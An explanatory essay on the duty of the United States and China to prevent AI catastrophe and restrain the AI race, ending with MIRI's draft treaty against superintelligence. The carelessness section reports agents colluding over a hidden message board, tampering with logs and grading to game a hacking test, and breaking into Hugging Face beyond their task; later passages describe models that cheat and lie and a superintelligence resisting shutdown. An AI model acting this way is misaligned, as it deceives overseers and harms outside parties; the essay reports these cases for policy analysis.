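# The duty of leading AI nations to prevent catastrophe and restrain the AI race

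## What the worst outcomes are and which states can prevent them

A few states control the companies, computer chips and laws that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. Many scientists, executives and officials argue that these states therefore have a duty to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe, and to restrain the competition that makes one more likely. Others reply that no state will give up this advantage, or that none should, because a less scrupulous rival would gain it.

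"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these include models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which can work as "agents" that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. The leading AI nations are the states whose territory, companies or supply chains are essential to frontier AI, chiefly the United States and China. A worst-case outcome is harm on the scale of mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or a war between great powers. AI has caused no such harm so far. The evidence consists of smaller events and tests, and much of the dispute is about how far one can extrapolate from them.

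Three routes lead to such an outcome. A developer or user may do serious harm without intending it (carelessness). A person, group or state may use AI to do serious harm on purpose (malice). Or rivals may rush and cut back on safety because each fears the other will get ahead (racing).

### Carelessness

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills but had not asked any of them to attack an outside company. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

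The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known vulnerability. The agent has to exploit it and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Because of an oversight, some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and came across traces of one another, because they all installed software from the same internal store. On 8 July one agent started a message board by creating directories in the store's cache. More than fifty others joined within hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

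According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, the agents found a way to cheat in less than four hours by working out how ExploitGym generates its flags. But they had wrongly concluded from the published description of the test that the scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong route. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which METR understands OpenAI never built. They tried to swap the target software for an easier version and to tamper with the logs and the grading. Some deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted.

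The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. One agent found login credentials for the platform and later designed a malicious upload that made its server return unrelated files. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined in. The investigators inferred the agents' motives from their "chain of thought", the text a model produces while it works through a task. The most common motive was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it, and a lesser one was to steal answers. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their assigned task and went ahead anyway, although Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

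The details call for some caution because the investigators had to rely on AI tools, which METR itself considers often unreliable, to read much of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The inquiry did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. Still, nobody disputes that the company intended no attack, that some tasks were unsolvable, and that supposedly isolated agents had a way to communicate.

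The episode hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its makers' intentions could have done catastrophic damage. Dario Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He presents this as a worry rather than a calculation, and his view of OpenAI deserves some discount because he heads its rival Anthropic. Other companies share the underlying problem, though. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

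### Malice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured one part of how much the same skills could help someone who wanted to cause harm. It built Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network to date, without deliberately planting a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so twelve times out of twelve. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

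Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the full test conditions, which affect how to interpret that number. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI applies to the public version. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most real ones.

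A criminal who uses the public version has to get past the safeguards. Safeguards are less of an obstacle with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run it themselves. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove the safeguards from such a model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* added a demonstration in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

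Attackers have begun to use this. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it partly blames on cheap, capable open models. The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new capability from the tools. So far, then, AI has made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, which is far short of causing mass death. The people most worried about malice fear attacks on essential services or help with making biological weapons, and a network test provides no evidence about the second.

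### Racing

A race can push a careful developer to take risks it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs its safeguards against dangerous capabilities, shows how one company's shortcut could lower another's standards. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025 so that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company set conditions for doing so, including that it would first judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk and would publicly admit the change.

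Haste makes carelessness worse because it leaves people less time to find mistakes. Constantin reported that AISI had four days, 10 to 13 November 2026, to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November, and AISI's findings came out two weeks after that. OpenAI tightened the safeguards at launch, and four days may have been enough to deal with what this test found, but they would hardly be enough to repair a serious fault in the model itself. Whether haste contributed to the July break-in is unknown.

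The intervals may shrink further. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. He gives this as one of his two reasons for slowing development.

Racing also helps malicious actors, since a company that competes for users has a motive to give its model away to anyone. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper on the website of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how this works in China. Most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Wide adoption then helps the labs improve their models faster, which brings more adoption. By March 2026 developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Some of this is plainly good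 for the world, but no one can recall weights once other people have downloaded them, so a lab that misjudges a model's dangers can't undo the release.

An AI race between governments can itself be dangerous, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI has a reason to sabotage or attack the rival before it does.

### Where the companies, chips and tools are

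OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the leading closed models, are all American, and so is most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, puts 72% of the AI computing power ("compute") sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

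China's weak point is chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the Chinese-owned share of the world's leading chips at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but that count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s through 2025 (with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of all the compute in China. Including them would bring the Chinese share to perhaps 7 or 8%.

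Neither the United States nor China makes advanced chips alone. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced of them. South Korean companies supply most of the specialised memory. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan makes other essential equipment. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

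With so little compute one might expect Chinese models to be years behind. They are months behind, and the exact number depends on who is measuring and what:

- Across general abilities, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January.
- In hacking, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. AISI's estimate for the best open models, which Semafor reported in August, was four to seven months, and AISI had measured six to ten in 2025.
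- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

If a lag of six to seven months holds, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills by about the middle of 2027. AISI warned that its figure does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps of 2026. Even so, on any of these estimates, safeguards that only American companies apply will delay the spread of such skills by some months, after which Chinese decisions about publishing weights will matter a great deal.

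### What each government can compel

The United States' strongest control is over hardware. Its export controls, the legal limits on selling technology abroad, cover advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and many foreign products that rely on American technology. The government has much more power over American developers than it uses. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, requiring companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House now reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk under a voluntary framework, which leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Congress could make these reviews mandatory.

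Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI services capable of shaping public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules are largely meant to control political content, and as written in 2023 they exempt models not offered to the public in China. The government could probably still use its wider authority over companies to stop a Chinese lab from publishing model weights, which no other state can do.

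The other states have narrower powers. The Netherlands decides which machines ASML may export and has never let the most advanced ones go to China. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan can require licenses for their own exports. The European Union has few frontier developers but can set conditions for anyone who sells models there.

### How governments took up the issue

- **November 2023:** At Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries, among them the United States and China, and the EU acknowledge that frontier AI could do "catastrophic" harm.
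- **May 2024:** At a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promise to publish plans for managing severe risks.
- **November 2024:** Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- **February 2025:** The Paris summit shifts its emphasis to investment; China signs the declaration, and the United States and Britain decline.
- **July 2025:** Washington publishes an AI plan titled "Winning the Race"; three days later Beijing proposes a world organisation for AI cooperation.
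- **February 2026:** India hosts the next summit in the series, in New Delhi.
- **June 2026:** The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warns that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months.
- **September 2026:** The US government begins to use "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general.

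## Why leading states are said to have a duty

A government that could prevent a disaster does not automatically have a duty to prevent it. The argument that the leading AI nations do have such a duty needs three premises:

1. Frontier AI, developed the way companies develop it now, carries a serious risk of a worst-case outcome.
2. The leading AI nations can reduce that risk substantially at a cost they can bear, and nobody else can do it for them.
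3. A state that can prevent grave harm to others at a bearable cost ought to do so, especially if the harm would start on its territory, if its policies make the harm likelier, or if it profits from the dangerous activity.

If all three hold, the leading AI nations ought to prevent these outcomes and to restrain the race to the extent that it makes them more likely.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues make most of this argument in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). The twenty-five scholars, four of them at Chinese universities, want governments to enforce standards against recklessness and misuse. They fear that without such standards, companies, militaries and governments will cut corners on safety to gain a competitive edge, and everyone else will have to deal with the results. They concede that researchers disagree about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them, so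 even the first premise needs some defence.

### How much risk is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), stated the first premise for technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at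 least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom's types of vulnerability match carelessness, malice and racing fairly well. In a Type-0 case, people go ahead with a technology because they have misjudged a hidden risk. American physicists made a smaller mistake of this kind before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. They predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. In a Type-1 case, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it, as they could if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In a Type-2a case, powerful actors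 can cause devastation and have incentives to do so or to risk it. Bostrom imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project calculating a 1% chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere, and perhaps going ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

That last example shows why the types matter. A company that rushes out a dangerous model for fear of a rival looks careless, because it intends no harm. But if it already knows the risk, better testing won't change its decision. It needs some reason to believe that the rival will wait too.

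Bostrom's remedies have attracted more criticism than his diagnosis. He argues that to survive a Type-1 technology, states would have to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing mass destruction. He pictures everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck that continuously uploads video and sound, and estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. A state that valued privacy too highly to take adequate precautions would be a "delinquent" member of the international community. Bostrom grants that such a system could protect despotic regimes from rebellion, and that a world government might fall permanently into the hands of a bad ideology. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making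 the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

The surveillance objection has less force against controls on frontier AI, at least for now. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips from a handful of manufacturers, so a government can supervise a few companies instead of its whole population. Bostrom says that restricting materials works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are widely available. Open-weight models move AI towards the second situation. If someone publishes the weights of a model that can help to kill millions, governments will have few options except watching everyone who might run it. People who dread such surveillance therefore have a reason to favour earlier and narrower controls.

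Others reject the first premise as too speculative to justify regulation. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain, whereas there is no consensus that it threatens human existence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reply in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) by invoking the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a failure to act against serious or irreversible damage. They point out that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But Sunstein also wants regulators to choose the least costly effective measure. His position makes inspections and tests easy to justify, but anyone who proposes a measure that would delay new medicines by a decade needs better evidence about the size of the risk.

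### Four grounds for singling out a state

Participants in the debate give four reasons why dealing with a sufficiently serious risk should fall to the United States or China rather than to everyone equally: these states have the capacity to act, they control the territory where the danger arises, their policies contribute to the race, and they benefit most from the technology.

The political philosopher David Miller, in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), examined similar grounds for deciding who must put right a bad situation when many could. One intuitive ground is capacity, by which the best swimmer on the beach should save the drowning child. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) explains that Miller thinks this principle combines how effectively someone can help with how much of a burden helping would be, and the two can favor different people. The best swimmer may also be the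 most afraid of the water. In AI, the United States can act most effectively because it has authority over the leading closed developers and much of the chip supply. It also has the biggest lead to lose, so restraint could be a greater burden for it than for anyone else.

One argument assigns the duty to the state that controls the dangerous activity through its laws. This argument is strong before a model is released but weak afterwards. Once people around the world have downloaded a Chinese model's weights, the Chinese government has no more control over a copy in Brazil than the Brazilian government does, and probably less.

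A state's own contribution to the danger is the most demanding moral ground for a duty, because the duty to stop making things worse is usually stricter than the duty to rescue. When the United States publishes a plan called "Winning the Race", it gives China a reason to hurry, and Chinese progress then becomes an argument for the United States to hurry. But each side can describe its own policy as a reaction to the other's, and nobody has a good way to divide the blame between them.

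Benefiting from AI seems the weakest reason to make a particular state act. People everywhere gain from free Chinese models, and it would be odd to say that using one gives a shopkeeper in Nairobi a duty to govern frontier AI. Benefit is more useful for deciding who should pay. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, argues that a state should distribute the costs of its duty according to the source of that duty where possible, and use other grounds to cover any shortfall. On that approach, if America's duty rests partly on its gains from AI, the companies that made those gains should pay for inspectors before taxpayers do.

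According to a thesis by Dzah, Miller's later theory gives equal weight to six factors: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, responsibility for outcomes, capacity, benefit and community (shared ties such as a common nationality). Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities*, objects that under a theory of this kind, states that caused suffering can escape the duty to remedy it. For example, a country that recklessly started a race might leave a richer neighbour to deal with the consequences. This is a real problem when a state has a duty on some grounds but not others. The Netherlands can do a great deal through ASML's machines but has done little to feed a race between superpowers, so its duty rests mainly on its capacity. All four grounds support a duty for the United States and China. People can weigh the grounds differently and still agree that both countries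 have a duty, though they will disagree about how much each should do.

Miller's argument should also be applied to AI with care, because he was writing about suffering that already exists. An AI catastrophe has no victims yet and no known cause, so it is harder to establish a state's contribution in advance, and more of the argument for a duty has to rest on capacity and control.

Even undisputed capacity does not give a state the standing to act for everyone. *Special Responsibilities* (2012), by Mlada Bukovansky and five other scholars of international relations, examines how great powers came to carry extra burdens over nuclear weapons, climate change and global finance. It treats these responsibilities as an arrangement that depends on other states accepting it, in a world where states are legally equal but very unequal in power. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example,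 five states may keep nuclear weapons but must negotiate towards disarmament, while the other members forgo such weapons. Many of those members complain that the five have not met their obligation. No comparable agreement exists for AI. If a superpower appoints itself guardian of frontier AI, governments such as India's or Brazil's may therefore see it as claiming a privilege.

### What international law already asks of states

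Companies build the models, but their responsibility for safety doesn't rule out a duty for governments. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 gives those who develop frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", but it also lists nations alongside companies, civil society and academia among the actors with a role to play. Similarly, an airline has to maintain its planes, and the government still has to check that it does. A company also can't restrain its competitors, and their shortcuts may tempt it to lower its own standards, as OpenAI's framework allows.

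International law has long held governments responsible for harm that private businesses cause across a border. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged farmland in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada responsible, on the principle that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and should have given a warning. The court held that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

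The word "knowingly" leaves a loophole, because a government that never examines its AI companies could claim ignorance. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, mostly closed this loophole in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The test for a risk is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, and the articles require states to keep looking for dangerous activities. They also cover a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people would describe the risk from AI.

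The articles set a standard of due diligence, which means a state must make a real effort but need not guarantee success. The Commission explains this standard by citing the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned warships that British shipyards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that a government need only take the care it ordinarily takes in its domestic affairs. The tribunal rejected this argument and said that a neutral state whose laws are inadequate must amend them. One could say the same today to the United States, whose reviews of frontier models are voluntary, and to China, whose rules leave out models not offered to the Chinese public.

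In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion. The Court extended the duty to a global harm to which every state contributes, rejecting some states' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another. The Court expects more from states with greater capabilities, and it recognises a separate duty to cooperate, because uncoordinated efforts may achieve little. According to a passage reproduced in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions by private companies.

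Applied to AI, due diligence would require a government to find out what its frontier developers are doing, assess the dangers before a release, enforce its rules with some vigilance, and warn and consult other countries. Under proposals by Bengio and colleagues, for example, developers would register frontier systems and report incidents, outside auditors would have on-site access from the start of development, and developers would have to show that the risks were acceptable. The government would need the legal power to halt a system that failed this test. These measures would have made someone outside OpenAI responsible for asking beforehand whether supposedly isolated agents could reach each other and the internet, though they would not have guaranteed that the company's agents stayed out of Hugging Face in July 2026.

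It is unsettled whether existing due diligence obligations in international law extend to AI. Coco and Dias (2023), in *Handle with Care*, apply them to AI, whereas a commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, says only that international law "arguably" requires care over AI agents. *A general obligation of due diligence* (2024) disputes that a duty automatically covering every kind of activity can be derived from *Corfu Channel* and the no-harm rule. Governments have also disagreed about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of UN experts wrote that states "should not", rather than must not, knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. France, Estonia and several other countries have since declared that they regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding.

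The Commission's articles also apply only to harm through "physical consequences" that flow from the nature of the activity. They cover a weapons stockpile because it might explode, but not because someone might use the weapons in a war. By analogy, they might cover an AI system that escaped its developer's control and wrecked a power grid, although a lawyer could argue that software has no physical quality. They probably would not cover a model that helped a terrorist, and they are even less likely to cover an arms race. In the climate opinion, the Court set a stringent standard partly because science had established the risk beyond dispute, whereas the risk of losing control over AI is still disputed. Neither text binds states by itself. The opinion is advisory, and no UN treaty had come out of the articles by 2015, according to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary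 damage from hazardous activities* (2015). The no-harm rule therefore gives decent support to a duty to supervise careless developers, weaker support to a duty to stop malicious users, and very little to a duty to stop racing.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines how victims are compensated in other fields, for example through strict liability (paying for damage without proof of fault) and shared compensation funds. According to the paper, arms-race dynamics make such schemes hard to agree on. They would also do little about the worst outcomes, since there may be nobody left to pay or receive compensation.

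Human rights law might fill some of these gaps. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the right to life obliges states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies, which have no direct obligations under that law. The duty has no "physical consequences" test and can extend to victims abroad. Nor must the danger be imminent. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the UN Human Rights Committee considered rises in sea level 10 to 15 years away. Other precedents are stricter. In a policing case, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk" to particular individuals. The Human Rights Committee's express endorsement of precaution concerns environmental threats, so applying it to AI is an inference.

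The three scholars see a practical advantage in human rights law because courts and committees already exist to hear complaints. This helps little with the two states that matter most. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has ratified it without accepting the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. A resident of France could take the French government to the European court, but France controls little of frontier AI. The right to life therefore mainly adds a reason that applies at home, because a government owes this protection to its own people as well as to foreigners.

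Another objection is that a government owes its citizens security before it owes anyone else restraint. Most people accept some priority for compatriots, but it is mainly a priority in whom to help. A state may build hospitals at home before it pays for them abroad, but it may not pump its sewage over the border to save money for the hospitals. The International Law Commission similarly holds that states may develop their resources to meet their people's needs but must take other states' interests into account. In many of the worst cases these interests coincide, since an engineered pandemic or a hijacked internet would also hurt the country where it started. The question is harder when restraint would lower the risk of an accident for everyone but expose a state's own citizens to a rival that showed no restraint. No general principle about compatriots can settle that case without some estimate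 of what the rival would do.

### What a state owes if its rival does nothing

Premise 2 is much more plausible for the United States and China together than for either alone. If Washington halted every American developer tomorrow, Chinese companies would reach the same point within months. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing model weights, American companies would keep advancing the frontier as before. This may seem to imply that nobody has to hold back until they are assured that their rivals will too.

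Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone who keeps the rules where nobody else does merely makes himself a prey to others. AI Safety Fundamentals, a course on AI risk, applies a similar argument to AI developers. A developer who expects someone else to deploy AI unsafely has a reason to cut corners and get there first, even if it fully understands the danger, and its haste may then push the other to cut more corners. Bostrom thinks caution by one party may not help much in a Type-2a case and would do practically nothing in a Type-1 case. He thinks it could help in a Type-0 case, provided that less careful actors do not rush in behind the careful one.

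But the objection applies only to some precautions, because many work whatever the rival does. A state that inspects its own developers makes an accident on its territory less likely even if its rival inspects nobody. Guarding model weights against theft, investigating incidents and warning other countries about them, and stopping criminals at home from misusing AI also reduce risk without the rival's cooperation. Some of these measures help a state to compete, since a rival can use the weights it steals. A state therefore has these duties whatever its rival does. Duties to accept a long halt to development, a ceiling on training compute or a ban on some military use depend on reciprocity, because a state that accepted such limits alone could end up worse off, and the world possibly no safer, if its rival carried on.

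A third kind of restraint falls between these two. A state can exercise it without falling behind because it already has a lead. With a lead of some months over the best Chinese models, the United States could insist on several weeks of outside testing before a release, instead of the four days that GPT-6.2 Astra got, and still be in front. The leader therefore seems to have a duty to accept this much delay even if other states do not. The delay would use up a larger share of the lead if the lead shrank to a few weeks, or if each delay also slowed the AI systems that help to build the next model. How much restraint a leader owes on its own thus depends partly on the size of its lead and the effects of delay, which can change every few months.

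A state with a conditional duty must also try to bring the condition about. Even Hobbes thought that everyone must seek peace as far as they have hope of obtaining it. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in its 2007 ruling on genocide in Bosnia, from which its climate opinion borrows the definition of due diligence. The Court held that a state cannot excuse itself by showing that its own efforts would not have been enough, because the combined efforts of several states might have been. Genocide is a special crime with its own treaty, so the ruling does not automatically apply to AI, but its reasoning seems morally right. A government that says it would slow down if its rival did should be proposing terms, helping to develop ways of checking compliance, and saying publicly what assurance it would accept. According to game theory, the rival may have no reason to agree, but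 a government that has never asked can't use the expected refusal as an excuse.

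## The case for a treaty against building superintelligence

A government that offers to slow down if its rival does too needs specific terms to propose. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a full set of terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would stop making general AI more capable, get every other country to stop as well, and maintain the halt for decades if necessary.

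### Why it would not matter who won

Developers build a modern AI system by running an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training. They don't write its goals into it, and nobody can read the numbers to find out what it will do in a new situation. MIRI's researchers therefore expect that a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks) would end up with goals its makers never chose, and that people could not correct it or switch it off. It might kill them to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

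Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not on course to solve this, since they have not solved easier problems: users can still talk models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie about it. In a much bigger case of cheating eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

If the argument is right, an American superintelligence would kill Americans as surely as a Chinese one would, and a more careful developer wouldn't help. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that no team could build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and avoid a catastrophe. It adds that careless companies often do well. Volkswagen is still a giant after cheating on emissions tests, and so is Boeing after playing down a flaw that contributed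 to 346 deaths.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the AI race as a coordination problem in which nobody gains from a machine that goes rogue, but each state has a reason to keep racing because AI brings real benefits along the way and no state wants to fall behind. One country cannot solve this problem by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries with no power over others would probably gain a couple of years.

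### What the draft would prohibit

Article I forbids states from developing superintelligence or letting anyone under their jurisdiction develop it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, the ban also covers work that materially advances towards one.

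The limits on training are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform:

- **Up to 10²² FLOP:** anyone may train a model without permission.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer has to open its code and data to inspection, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** training is illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
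- **Further training of models that predate the agreement:** illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit. The researchers wanted a margin of safety because algorithms keep improving. They call all their numbers best guesses.

States can enforce a limit on training operations only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. Running at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach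 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. Officials would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and could cap global production.

The most unusual restriction is on research. Article VIII covers methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Narrow applications such as drug discovery would remain legal. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think the limits on compute would fail without them. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year.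 After three more years at that rate, a developer would need about 4 × 10²² FLOP to reach an ability that takes 10²⁴ today.

Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council would decide by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body beneath it would track chips, test models and maintain the list of approved techniques. The Technical Body's director-general could tighten the limits immediately, but only for thirty days unless the Council agreed, and either country could veto the Technical Body's actions.

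The Council must approve any surprise inspection by consensus, and nothing in the draft stops a member from voting on its own case, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on its inspectors at the other's declared sites to catch the other cheating.

The researchers cite precedents for almost every article of the treaty. They say the precedents show only that states can accept such clauses, not whether the clauses would work for AI.

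| Article | Subject | Main precedents |
|---|---|---|
| I | Ban on superintelligence | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT); 1990s protocol against blinding laser weapons |
| III | Council and technical body | US–Soviet missile treaties, which left checking to each side; the board that oversees nuclear safeguards |
| IV | Limits on training | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons; Washington Naval Treaty (1922) |
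| V | Consolidation of chips | START I (1991), under which the superpowers exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons |
| VI | Chip production and sales | Inspections of missile factories under the INF Treaty (1987); Cold War export controls |
| VII | Checks on chip use | Sharing of missile-test data under START I; cameras at nuclear sites |
| VIII | Limits on research | US Atomic Energy Act (1946), which made nuclear weapons data secret from the moment of creation; Asilomar conference on genetic engineering (1975) |
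| IX | Enforcement of research limits | A centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work |
| X, XI | Surprise inspections and disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII | Sanctions and force | Chapter VII of the UN Charter; sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear programme |
| XIV | Revision | Review conferences of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention |
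| XV | Withdrawal | Chemical Weapons Convention; Outer Space Treaty; UN sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT |

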